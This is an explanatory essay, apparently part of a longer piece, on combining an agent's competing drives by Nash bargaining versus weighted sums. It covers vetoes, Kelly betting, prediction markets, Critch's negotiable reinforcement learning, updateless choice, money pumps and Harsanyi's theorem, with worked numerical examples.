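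Deadlock is common when people divide goods that can't be cut up, because there may not be enough good items for everyone. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues showed in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* that choosing the division with the largest product of utilities is strikingly fair even for such goods. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) handles deadlock in two steps, as Caragiannis and colleagues did. The first step maximizes the number of parties with utility above zero, and the second maximizes the product of those parties' utilities. If two parties want only the same item, one gets it and the second step leaves the other out. *Dividing Good and Better Items Among Agents with Bivalued Submodular Valuations* (2023) builds the first step into an algorithm by treating a party's first gain above zero as worth vastly more than any gain to a party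 that already has something.

This repair always gives an answer, but in a deadlock, a drive left at zero can no longer veto the outcome. The first step also counts drives without regard to their weights. Suppose three drives have weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. One option fully satisfies the first drive and leaves the other two at zero, while another leaves the first at zero and puts the other two barely above zero. If these are the only options and the agent can't draw lots, the repaired rule picks the second option because it puts two drives above zero instead of one.

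The second step can also bring back the problem of scale. If one option satisfies only the first drive and another satisfies only the second, the rule has to compare the first drive's utility with the second's. Multiplying either drive's utilities by a constant can then change the result, which the product rule was supposed to prevent.

### What a weight can and can't express

Apart from such ties, rescaling a drive's utilities has no effect under the product rule, because it leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Changing the drive's weight does have an effect. If one option gives a drive twice as much utility as another, the drive raises that option's score relative to the other's by about 0.7% when its weight is 0.01, and by about 7% when its weight is 0.1.

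The sum rule multiplies each drive's weight by its scale, so only their product affects the choice, which hides the difference between the two. Garrabrant described this as two problems disguised as one: how likely one is to be each person, and how to compare people's utilities.

Ignoring scale prevents a party from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, but it also means that a party with more at stake gets no extra weight. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which Alice and Bob divide a pile of tokens. Say there are 100, each worth one cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 tokens, so Alice ends up with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. If they can pay each other, Bob should take all the tokens and give Alice half of the billion dollars. The post argues that Alice's willingness to sell her tokens shows that the stakes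 are comparable. A commenter doubted that an equal split of the money was fair, since it gives Bob no credit for his ability to turn tokens into millions.

The drives in one mind have no money, but they might trade something else that both value, such as hours. The post also suggests letting parties trade their weights, which would let influence shift over time.

Stakes can also enter when the parties settle several matters together. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a budget to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two moral theories. The first cares much more about the budget and slightly prefers killing one. The second cares much more about not killing and slightly prefers helping homeless people. The cells give the utilities of the first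 theory and then the second:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as separate choices, she tosses a fair coin for each and both theories get an expected utility of zero. If she treats them as one choice with four options, she lets two die and spends the money on extinction risk, and both theories get 9 because she follows each one on the matter where its stakes are higher.

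Greaves and Cotton-Barratt counted this dependence against the bargaining approach. No one can put every decision in a lifetime into a single calculation, and any smaller grouping is somewhat arbitrary. They tentatively concluded that the approach was inferior to at least one version of the sum rule. That version first puts the theories on a common scale, for example by making their utilities equally spread out over the available options. If the theories treat two matters as separable and the scale stays fixed, adding gives the same answer whether one decides the matters together or separately.

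These sources also differ on where the weights come from. For people, Garrabrant took each person's weight to be the probability of being that person, judged before one knows who one is. He thought this was more like an empirical question, though hard to separate from the question of where prior probabilities come from. For moral theories, the weight is the person's credence in each theory. A drive is neither a person one might turn out to be nor a theory that might turn out to be true, so its weight needs another source. Garrabrant stipulated two thirds for saving the world and one third for video games.

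### Splitting and copying a drive

Once the weights are fixed, the product rule doesn't care whether one counts a drive once or counts identical parts of it separately. If a drive with utility $x$ is split into two parts with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the score is the same:

$$x^{\alpha}\, x^{\beta} = x^{\alpha+\beta}$$

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this clone independence, and it is an advantage over some other rules. Suppose a person always follows the moral theory in which she has the most credence. If she has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, she follows the first. If she then distinguishes two nearly identical versions of the first theory and gives each 30%, she switches to the second, although her moral views have hardly changed.

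Clone independence assumes that when a drive is split, the parts share its original weight. If every drive on the list automatically gets an equal weight, a drive can gain weight by being copied. One of three equal drives has a third of the total weight, but if it splits into two, the pair has half. The repair for deadlock is also vulnerable to splitting, because its first step counts parties. In the example with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the strong drive could win by splitting into three, even if the parts kept a total weight of 0.98.

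The parts must also have exactly the same goal. Suppose a drive to see friends has a weight of 0.1 and counts every hour with a friend equally. Spending all the hours with Ann and none with Bob would satisfy it as well as splitting them between the two. Now suppose two drives replace it, one for seeing Ann and one for seeing Bob, each with a weight of 0.05. The total weight is the same, but a plan that leaves Bob out now scores zero, so splitting the drive has created a veto.

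### One video-game drive or five

The AM-GM boundary separates the ordinary averages taken within each party from the geometric average taken across parties. The geometric average gives each party a veto, so the list of parties determines who holds one.

Garrabrant worked through an example with the agent who wants to save the world and play video games. The agent might find itself in any of five worlds, numbered 1 to 5. An hour spent on saving the world achieves twice as much in world 2 as in world 1, and five times as much in world 5. Let $p_i$ be the share of its time that the agent would spend on saving the world in world $i$. The world-saving drive has a weight of 2/3 and a utility proportional to

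$$S = p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$$

At first, he gave the agent a single video-game drive with a weight of 1/3. Its utility is the total time left for games across the five worlds, $5 - p_1 - p_2 - p_3 - p_4 - p_5$. Under the product rule, the agent then spends all its time playing games in worlds 1 and 2 and all its time saving the world in worlds 3, 4 and 5.

Both drives do better than they would under a fixed split of two thirds to one third in every world. $S$ rises from 10 to 12, and the average share of time for games rises from 33% to 40%. Both can gain because time for games moves to the worlds in which the agent can do little, which leaves more time for the other drive in the worlds in which it can do a lot.

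In the last three worlds, however, the agent never plays a game. Garrabrant thought this misrepresented the video-game drive. The desire to save the world may apply equally to every world the agent might be in, but the desire to play games is mostly about playing in *this* world, and games in another possible world don't make up for missing them here.

He therefore replaced the single video-game drive with five, one for each world, and divided the weight of 1/3 among them. Each has a weight of 1/15 and a utility of $1 - p_i$. If we multiply the logarithm of the score by 15, the agent now maximizes

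$$10 \ln S + \ln(1-p_1) + \ln(1-p_2) + \ln(1-p_3) + \ln(1-p_4) + \ln(1-p_5)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives $1 - p_i = S/(10i)$. If $S = 10$, this holds in all five worlds at once, and the share of time left for games in world $i$ is $1/i$.

| World | Fixed split | One video-game drive | Five video-game drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
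| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/5 |
| World-saving score, $S$ | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Average time for games | 33% | 40% | 46% |

The first five rows show the share of time spent on saving the world. Each world's video-game drive holds a veto only in the last column, because a share of 1 in any world would give that world's drive zero. With a single video-game drive for all the worlds, a world without games is acceptable as long as another world has some.

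The agent still spends no time on saving the world in world 1, but this doesn't exploit the world-saving drive, which benefits more from time in worlds where it can achieve more. In world 5, the video-game drive gets only a fifth of the time, less than its side's original third. Because the world-saving drive covers all five worlds, the agent shifts its effort toward the world where that effort does the most good.

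This arrangement assumes that the drives bargain before the agent knows which world it is in, and that the agent keeps the bargain afterward. Garrabrant noted that one might argue for even more games, since the parts in other worlds aren't present to enforce the deal, but he found it hard to imagine a good argument for fewer.

When the video-game side is counted as five drives instead of one, each with its own veto, the world-saving score falls from 12 to 10, the same as under the fixed split. The video-game side gains time even though its total weight stays the same.

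### Where to draw the boundary

To tell whether the agent has one video-game drive or five, Garrabrant suggested asking it a question before it knows which world it is in. Would it rather have more games in total, concentrated in a few possible futures, or fewer games spread evenly across them? He thought his own drive would choose the even spread.

That answer is consistent with five drives, but also with a single drive for which the first hour of games in any world is worth much more than the tenth, since such a drive would prefer an even spread too. The single drive would not give each world a veto, because a world without games would lower its expected utility without bringing it to zero. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to ask whether *any* amount of extra play elsewhere could make up for a world with none.

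Two commenters on Garrabrant's posts proposed a more general test: use the arithmetic average for things that are commensurable (measurable on a common scale of value) and the geometric average for things that are not. One of them described a party as a cluster whose members will sacrifice for each other when the gains outweigh the losses. By this test, hours with Ann and hours with Bob belong to one party if the person would trade one for the other. Games in different worlds belong to separate parties if no number of hours in one can make up for losing an hour in another.

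The test fits the five-worlds example well, but it did not settle every case even for the two people who proposed it. One found it strange to treat different views about the facts as incommensurable when a single person holds them all. The other thought this could be reasonable, because two ways of understanding the world may both work well yet be very hard to translate into each other. The test also rewards a drive for refusing to trade. If the drive's parts declare their interests incommensurable, each part gets a veto, and the drive may benefit as the video-game side did.

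Garrabrant wrote that the right place for the boundary between clusters depends on context, and he gave no fixed rule for drawing it. He was willing to let some of his own subagents exploit each other in some situations but not in others. He thought the same question arises for families, countries and species. One member with enormous utilities can take everything if the clusters are too large, but if they are too small, the agent may choose among options in proportion to their utilities and never really maximize anything.

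One commenter's puzzle shows what can go wrong with small clusters. An agent faces a suitcase with a six-digit lock. A correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess is worth 1, and passing is worth 9. The agent values only the current turn's payoff, not what a guess might teach it. Suppose it uses Thompson sampling and treats each of the million combinations as a separate hypothesis. Under every hypothesis, the best action is to enter that hypothesis's combination, so the agent never passes and averages about 1.000009 per turn. If a single hypothesis covers all the combinations, the agent averages over them before choosing, so it passes and gets a certain 9.

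The commenter pointed out that the mistake comes from picking the best action under each hypothesis before combining them, not from the geometric average. The agent would make the same mistake if it added up votes for those actions. Even so, the agent's uncertainty about the lock is the same whether it counts one party or a million, and it gains almost eight units a turn just by counting one.

The list of parties may not be a fact about the agent. In a comment on Garrabrant's post comparing utilitarians and egalitarians, Charlie Steiner objected that humans don't have utility functions. He argued that they are physical systems we model by assigning them utility functions, so different modelers can reach an impasse about what a person really wants. The objection is stronger for drives, because they don't have separate bodies to count, as people do. One observer might say the woman choosing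 a job has a single drive to see friends, while another might find a separate drive for each friend. Both descriptions could fit everything she has done so far, but the product rule would produce different vetoes under each.

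## Kelly betting, and how a drive's influence grows or shrinks

So far, each drive has kept the same weight. If drives also make predictions, an agent may have reason to give more weight to those that predict well. Kelly betting, one of the techniques Garrabrant grouped under geometric rationality, shows how this could work. In a group of Kelly bettors, money moves to those whose predictions come true.

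### How much to stake on a good bet

Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and a gambler can bet on it at even odds, so that each dollar he stakes either doubles or disappears. If he stakes a fraction $f$ of his wealth on heads, his wealth is multiplied by $1+f$ after heads and by $1-f$ after tails. The expected logarithm of this factor is

$$g(f) = 0.6 \ln(1+f) + 0.4 \ln(1-f)$$

To find the maximum, set the derivative to zero:

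$$\frac{0.6}{1+f} - \frac{0.4}{1-f} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = 0.2$$

The gambler should stake 20% of his wealth. The logarithm of his wealth then grows by an average of about 0.020 a round, so his wealth typically grows by about 2% a round.

The rule comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who receives results early over an unreliable private wire. At even odds, the gambler should bet a fraction of his money equal to the chance that the wire is right minus the chance that it is wrong. Kelly showed that the gambler's money then grows at the rate at which the wire carries information, as Claude Shannon had defined it.

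Staking everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 each round, compared with 1.04 for the Kelly bet. But a single tails leaves the gambler with nothing. His chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6%, and the probability of ruin approaches one as the rounds continue. The table shows what happens to \$100 over 100 flips.

| Stake each round | Expected wealth | Wealth after 60 heads and 40 tails |
|---|---|---|
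| 10% | \$724 | \$450 |
| 20% | \$5,050 | \$749 |
| 40% | about \$220,000 | \$78 |
| 100% | about \$8.3 billion | \$0 |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but typical wealth peaks at a stake of 20%. The \$8.3 billion comes entirely from the case of 100 heads in a row, which has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-23}$.

Many people bet badly on such a coin. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) describes an experiment in which 61 finance-minded students and young investment professionals bet on a coin with a 60% chance of heads. Of these, 28% lost everything, 18 participants staked all their money on a single flip, and two thirds bet on tails at least once.

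### The long-run argument and Samuelson's objection

The usual argument for the Kelly bet is about the long run. Each round adds a term to the logarithm of wealth, so by the law of large numbers the logarithm's average growth per round approaches its expected value. A gambler who maximizes expected log growth will therefore, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

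Kelly's argument assumes that the betting continues indefinitely and that the gambler reinvests his winnings. If the game ended after a set number of bets, Kelly wrote, the best stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should stake the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest expected return.

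In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), the economist Paul Samuelson criticized the belief that maximizing the geometric mean at each stage also maximizes, or nearly maximizes, the expected utility of final wealth. He later granted, in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted 2011), that over enough plays, someone who maximizes the mean log of wealth would almost certainly finish ahead of someone who bets according to his own taste for risk. But the probability of finishing ahead doesn't account for how much each person stands to win or lose.

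The best stake can be different for gamblers whose utility isn't logarithmic. Suppose one gambler values every dollar equally. Since the flips are independent, her expected final wealth is her starting wealth multiplied by the expected factor for each round, so she does best by staking everything each time, however many rounds there are. Another gambler, whose utility is minus one divided by his wealth, is more cautious than a Kelly bettor. He should stake about 10% in every round, and playing more rounds doesn't move his best stake toward the Kelly bettor's 20%.

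Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, uses this kind of case in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*. He cites the economist Jan Mossin, who found that people with logarithmic or power utility functions can treat each bet as if it were their last. So repeating the bets doesn't make every sensible gambler a Kelly bettor. Demski concludes that Kelly betting is a decent rule of thumb mainly because people's utility seems to be roughly logarithmic in money.

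*Why Bet Kelly?* largely agrees but finds more truth in the long-run argument. Suppose money is useful in proportion to its amount up to some limit, and any money beyond that is worthless. If a person still has many favorable bets ahead, the value of their money today turns out to be roughly logarithmic in its amount.

William Ziemba, who has long defended Kelly betting for investors, accepted Samuelson's points as theoretically correct. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, describes a simulation in which a bettor started with \$1,000 and made 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. In 1,000 trials, the median Kelly bettor finished with \$17,269, and 166 finished with more than \$100,000. But 130 finished with no more than they started with, and the worst result was \$18. Staking half the Kelly amount reduced the median to \$8,043 and the number who failed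 to get ahead to 46.

### Each future self owns a share

Garrabrant gives a different argument for the Kelly bet that applies even to a single flip. Before a person sees how the coin landed, she has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. Garrabrant treats both as having a stake in her decision, so each owns a share of her money in proportion to its probability. If she has \$100 and the chance of heads is 60%, her heads-self owns \$60 and her tails-self owns \$40. Each bets all its money on the outcome it will see. The \$40 on tails cancels \$40 of the \$60 on heads, leaving the Kelly bet of \$20 on heads.

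This is the same calculation as dividing a day between two drives. If she has $x$ dollars after heads, she has $200 - x$ after tails. The weighted sum $0.6x + 0.4(200-x)$ is highest when $x = 200$, which leaves the tails-self with nothing. The product $x^{0.6}(200-x)^{0.4}$ is highest when $x = 120$, which leaves the tails-self with \$80. The Kelly bet is therefore the Nash bargain between the two selves, with their probabilities as weights and having no money as the zero point.

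The bargain matters more when betting is costly. Suppose a winning bet pays only 95 cents on the dollar. If the two selves still bet separately, the person ends up with \$117 after heads and \$78 after tails. Betting on both sides wastes money, so the selves can gain by canceling their opposing bets. Under the product rule, she stakes \$17.89 on heads and nothing on tails. She still ends up with \$117 after heads, but now has \$82.11 after tails.

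Maximizing expected wealth, by contrast, puts all the money in one possible future, much as adding utilities put nearly all resources into the Cookie Monster's cookies. Garrabrant argues that total wealth across possible futures would matter more if a lucky future self could share its money with the unlucky ones, but money can't move between possible futures.

### Bets that add up

Garrabrant then adds two more bettors. The narrator, who has \$100, thinks the coin has a 60% chance of heads. A friend called Kelly (not the researcher) also has \$100 but thinks the chance is only 10%. Marge has \$200 and no view of her own. She thinks the narrator and Kelly are equally likely to be right, so she gives heads a 35% chance. All three bet at even odds, and the coin lands heads.

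| Bettor | Money | Chance of heads | Kelly bet | Money after heads | Next Kelly bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | \$100 | 60% | \$20 on heads | \$120 | \$24 on heads |
| Kelly | \$100 | 10% | \$80 on tails | \$20 | \$16 on tails |
| Narrator and Kelly together | \$200 | 35% | \$60 on tails | \$140 | \$8 on heads |
| Marge | \$200 | 35% | \$60 on tails | \$140 | \$8 on heads |

The last two rows are identical, so the narrator and Kelly together make the same bet as Marge, a single bettor who holds their combined money and the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. This wouldn't happen if everyone staked everything on the likelier outcome. The narrator's \$100 on heads would then cancel Kelly's \$100 on tails, while Marge would put \$200 on tails.

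In the five-worlds example, by contrast, counting the video-game drive as five drives changed what the agent did. Here, the smallest parties are each bettor's possible future selves, and they stay the same however the bettors are grouped. The narrator's and Kelly's heads-selves own \$60 and \$10, which add up to the \$70 that Marge's heads-self owns, and their tails-selves own \$40 and \$90, which add up to her tails-self's \$130.

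The group also learns as Marge does. At first, she thinks the narrator and Kelly are equally likely to be right. The narrator gave heads six times the probability that Kelly did, so after seeing heads, Marge uses Bayes' rule to revise the odds to 6 to 1 in the narrator's favor. The narrator now has \$120 and Kelly has \$20, which is also 6 to 1. Marge's new estimate of the chance of heads is 37/70, or about 53%. All her later bets still match the pair's, because her odds keep matching the ratio of their money.

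One can think of the pair as making two bets. They bet against each other, and the narrator wins six sevenths of their joint fund. They also bet together against the outside world, and the fund loses \$60.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved the general result. If Kelly bettors trade with each other until every bet has a taker, the market's probability $p_m$ for an event is the wealth-weighted average of their individual probabilities. If the event happens, a bettor who gave it a probability of $p_i$ has their wealth multiplied by

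$$\frac{p_i}{p_m}$$

This is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of credence. In a simulation with 100 bettors whose beliefs never changed, the market price still closely followed how often the event had happened, because money kept moving to the more accurate bettors.

### When drives bet influence

For drives, influence over the agent's choices takes the place of money. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch, another AI alignment researcher, found a similar pattern in a setting without money. Two parties build a machine to act for both of them, but they want different things and disagree about what the machine will observe. They choose a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

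Critch proved that any such policy can be described by a pair of starting weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. At every step, the machine chooses the action that maximizes

$$w_1\, P_1(o)\, E_1[U_1] + w_2\, P_2(o)\, E_2[U_2]$$

Here $P_1(o)$ is the probability that party 1's original beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed, given the machine's actions. $E_1[U_1]$ is party 1's expected utility from the action, according to party 1's updated beliefs. The other half of the sum has the same terms for party 2. The machine uses each party's beliefs to decide what would be good for that party, and it gives more priority to the party whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

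In the proof, the parties can choose between policies by lottery, so the set of expected utilities they can reach is convex. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of those utilities. Critch then treats the weights as the odds of an imaginary coin toss that decides which party's account of the world is true and whose utility counts. A policy that does best under this uncertainty has to update the odds as evidence comes in, and the updated odds are the shifting weights.

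Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a cake in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If a robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. No robot that keeps fixed weights on their utilities can do this. This bet looks better than splitting only because Alice and Bob disagree about the color. An onlooker who thought the colors equally likely would expect it to give each of them 15.

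The product rule would choose this bet too, because $27 \times 27$ is greater than $20 \times 20$. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing, and his veto doesn't prevent this because it applies only before the cake's color is known.

The theorem describes how each party's influence changes after the parties have settled the starting weights, which they might do by Nash bargaining. It doesn't guarantee either party a veto, or anything else. A policy that serves only one party can be Pareto optimal, and Critch notes that the theorem ignores what each party could get without an agreement.

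It also requires the parties to have different beliefs. If they expect the same observations, both weights change by the same factor and the balance never shifts. Critch and Russell show that the theorem then reduces to the ordinary sum rule. This seriously limits how well it applies to drives in one mind, because they may share the same memory and senses. A person's drive to work and her drive to see friends compete for her evenings, but they may have no separate forecasts to bet on.

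Demski connected the theorem to Kelly betting in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* (2021). He imagined a coalition of agents who choose a Pareto-optimal policy for themselves instead of for a machine. Since their weights change by Bayes' rule, they behave as if each were making Kelly bets with its share of influence. He found this odd because such bets often make no sense for a selfish member. A small change in weight usually doesn't affect the coalition's decision, but at a tipping point it can change the decision completely, so a selfish member would care a great deal about bets near those points and ignore bets that couldn't matter. Demski's answer is that the members bet this way for the good of the whole coalition, since any other pattern would miss some possible improvement.

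He also warned against treating influence as money that members spend to get things done. Weights act more like prices, because they determine how much of one member's utility the coalition will give up for another's.

### Fading without a veto

In the betting example, Kelly drops from \$100 to \$20 after one flip. She still has money because she gave heads a 10% chance, so in effect she staked \$10 on it. A party reaches zero only if it staked nothing on what happened. If Kelly had been certain of tails, she would have lost everything and, with nothing left to bet, could never have recovered.

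But a party can lose nearly everything without reaching zero. Each heads leaves Kelly with a fifth of her money, and each tails multiplies it by 1.8. If the narrator is right and 12 of the next 20 flips land heads, \$100 would shrink to less than a hundredth of a cent. Both of Kelly's future selves still own something at every flip, so the process never violates a veto.

The same process could make a drive's veto useless. Suppose two drives start with equal weights and make the same predictions as the narrator and Kelly. After three heads in a row, the odds between them are 216 to 1, so the drive that predicted badly has a weight of about 0.005. In the earlier choice between options A and B, its veto would then hold only if the floor were no higher than about $10^{-68}$, instead of about a thousandth. A drive that cares about people could lose its influence this way by making bad forecasts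 about something unrelated, like the color of a cake.

A drive's influence can also grow. Suppose a drive with a weight of 0.01 correctly gives a coin a 60% chance of heads, while a drive with a weight of 0.99 gives it 50%. The natural log of the ratio of the weak drive's weight to the strong drive's rises by an average of 0.020 per flip, the same as the growth rate of the Kelly bet. The two weights would become equal after about 230 flips.

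Betting less slows these changes. Some gamblers stake only half the Kelly amount, which Garrabrant describes as giving half their money to a part of themselves that defers to the market and makes no bet. At even odds, a half-Kelly bettor keeps at least half their money after any single flip, even if they thought the outcome was impossible. Beygelzimer and colleagues also ran their simulation with bettors who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, and wealth stayed much more evenly spread. This protected the less accurate bettors, but the group as a whole learned less well, because the market gave too much weight to recent results and its price became noisier.

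### One utility function is enough

A Kelly bettor doesn't need competing selves or drives. When a reader asked Garrabrant how Kelly betting fit his definition of geometric rationality, he replied that the definition was more about Nash bargaining. He conceded that one can write Kelly betting as maximizing a single utility function that is logarithmic in wealth, and so it satisfies the standard axioms.

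With that utility function, the expected utility of staking a fraction $f$ on the coin is $g(f)$ plus a constant, so the agent stakes 20%. It also refuses to risk everything, because having no money has a utility of minus infinity. An observer who sees an agent avoid ruin therefore can't tell whether its parts are bargaining or it has one utility function that drops steeply near zero.

Extra caution wouldn't settle the question either. Garrabrant considers a person whose utility is the logarithm of one dollar plus her wealth, and whose future selves also bargain. With \$100 and the 60% coin, she would stake about \$17 instead of \$20. But someone with a single, more sharply curved utility function could make the same bet. Garrabrant wasn't sure he endorsed being this cautious.

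The two explanations make different predictions when the agent can't choose the size of its bet. Suppose it has \$100 and must stake exactly \$90 on either heads or tails. An agent with logarithmic utility always picks heads. If its two future selves bargained, the agent would instead draw lots, picking heads about 61% of the time. Its heads-self would expect \$120 and its tails-self \$80, the same amounts they would get from the Kelly bet. An agent with a single utility function over wealth would never strictly prefer this draw to both bets, so a preference for drawing lots would be much better evidence of bargaining than an aversion to ruin would be.

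## Can a coherent agent keep the veto?

An agent that would rather draw lots than take either prize outright violates the independence axiom, one of the requirements that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on rational preferences. Under the axiom, an agent that prefers B to A must also prefer a lottery between C and B to the same lottery between C and A, for any third option C. The reasoning is that if the lottery yields C, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and if it doesn't, the agent faces the original choice.

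Garrabrant rejects this axiom. If he is mistaken, an agent that becomes more coherent may stop multiplying its drives together, and the weaker ones would then lose their veto.

### A couple choosing a city

Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, whom he treats as one agent with two parts. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like even more and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gave no utilities, so suppose they are as follows, with equal weights:

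| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the couple prefers Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of getting the job, and they will move to California if he does. They have to decide where to go if he doesn't.

| Fallback | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Product |
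|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.235 |
| Boston | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.192 |

Atlanta is now the better fallback. In the direct choice, switching from Boston to Atlanta cuts Bob's utility to a quarter and triples Alice's. Once California is likely, Bob expects to do well with either fallback, so the same switch lowers his expected utility by only an eighth, while it raises Alice's by 40%.

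The preference reverses when the chance of California passes one in eight. Under the sum rule it would never reverse, because the chance of California adds the same amount to both totals and shrinks the gap between them without changing which is larger. The conflict remains even if the couple can draw lots. With only the two cities available, they would most like a lottery that gives Boston a 7/12 chance. With an 80% chance of California, they would choose Atlanta as the fallback without a lottery.

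### A penny to change their minds

The usual defense of the axiom is that an agent who violates it can be money-pumped, or led through a series of offers to pay for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson (2022) defends the axioms of expected utility theory this way in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He requires that the agent know all the offers in advance, since an agent can lose to someone with better information without being irrational.

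In the pump, Alice and Bob choose Atlanta as their fallback, and the job falls through. Someone then offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they now compare only the two cities, they prefer Boston, so they pay. They end up in Boston with a penny less, although they could have chosen Boston as the fallback for free.

Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the offer. They are *updateless*, meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning which situation they are in. Bob's preferences do very well in the possible worlds where he gets the job, so he can accept a loss in this one. Garrabrant also imagines that the couple had decided on California without ever discussing a fallback, and that the offer was then withdrawn overnight. They could still ask which fallback they would have chosen beforehand, and go to Atlanta.

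The philosopher Edward McClennen developed a similar idea called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer something else. Petersen (2023) notes in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that AI alignment researchers often call resolute choice "updatelessness".

Suppose Alice and Bob can foresee what they will do but can't commit to a plan. They know that they would choose Boston if the job fell through, so their real prospects are 0.96 for Bob and 0.20 for Alice. They would rather have the 0.84 and 0.28 that they would get with Atlanta as the fallback. Each would give up as much as 0.04 of their utility in every outcome to make Atlanta binding, because $0.80 \times 0.24 = 0.96 \times 0.20 = 0.192$. An updateless couple would stick to Atlanta without giving up any utility.

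One commenter objected that the couple could do better by agreeing to go to Boston and having Bob more than compensate Alice for the move. Garrabrant agreed that if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities at that rate and make a payment. He had chosen a large, lifelong decision as his example because compensation might not work for it.

For most of his argument, Gustafsson assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what an agent can still reach. An updateless couple violates it because they care about California even when they can no longer reach it. He thinks resolute choice no longer looks like a way to escape money pumps once it is spelled out in detail.

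He has also made a related argument against ex ante prioritarianism. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, and the ex ante version applies this to what people can expect before chance has settled the outcome. The product rule has the same form because it adds the logarithms of expected utilities, and a logarithm gives more weight to gains that start from a lower level.

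His case translates easily into products. Suppose two parties have equal weights and a fair coin decides which of two choices the agent will face:

| Coin | Even option | Uneven option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5, 5 | 8, 3 |
| Tails | 5, 5 | 3, 8 |

After the toss, the even option scores 25 and the uneven option scores 24. An agent that applies the product rule at that point always picks the even option, so both parties expect 5. If it always picked the uneven option, both would expect 5.5, so following the rule one choice at a time makes both parties worse off in expectation.

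An updateless agent avoids this loss because it compares whole plans before the toss and picks the uneven plan, which scores $5.5 \times 5.5 = 30.25$. But if the coin lands heads, the agent knowingly gives one party 8 and the other 3, when it could have given them 5 each. Gustafsson argues that this abandons the concern for the worse off that made people prioritarians.

He also asks which moment the plan should start from. The first point in a decision diagram is arbitrary, because a larger diagram could always begin earlier. Starting from each agent's own first choice fails if one person chooses after heads and another after tails, since each would pick the even option. Starting from the beginning of time avoids that problem, but some people might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they had an expected level of well-being then. A single agent with a definite beginning is less exposed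 to the last two problems, but it still matters whether its drives bargained before or after the coin landed.

If we replace 8 and 3 with 11 and 0 in the same example, the uneven option scores zero after the toss, and the agent rejects it. Before the toss, the uneven plan still gives each party an expected utility of 5.5, so an updateless agent adopts it, even though one party is certain to end up with nothing. Updatelessness lets the agent keep the product rule without being harmed by the rule's inconsistency, but the veto then applies only to whole policies.

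### Harsanyi's theorem

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that generalizes the conflict. Suppose a group and each of its members have preferences that satisfy the standard axioms. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, and prefers one to the other whenever all its members do. Then the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

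For two parties, the main step is short. Because the group is indifferent whenever both members are, its score for a lottery can depend only on their expected utilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Mixing two lotteries mixes those expected utilities in the same proportions. A group that satisfies the axioms has a utility function of its own, so the mixture must also mix the group's scores in the same proportions. A score that always behaves this way has the form

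$$a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + c$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $c$ are constants. The product of two expected utilities doesn't have this form, since a coin toss between two options that score zero can score above zero.

The theorem leaves an agent with conflicting drives three options. It can add the drives' utilities and lose the veto. It can apply the product rule to expected utilities and give up the independence axiom. Or it can keep the axioms and a kind of veto, but then it will sometimes pick a lottery that is worse for every drive than an alternative.

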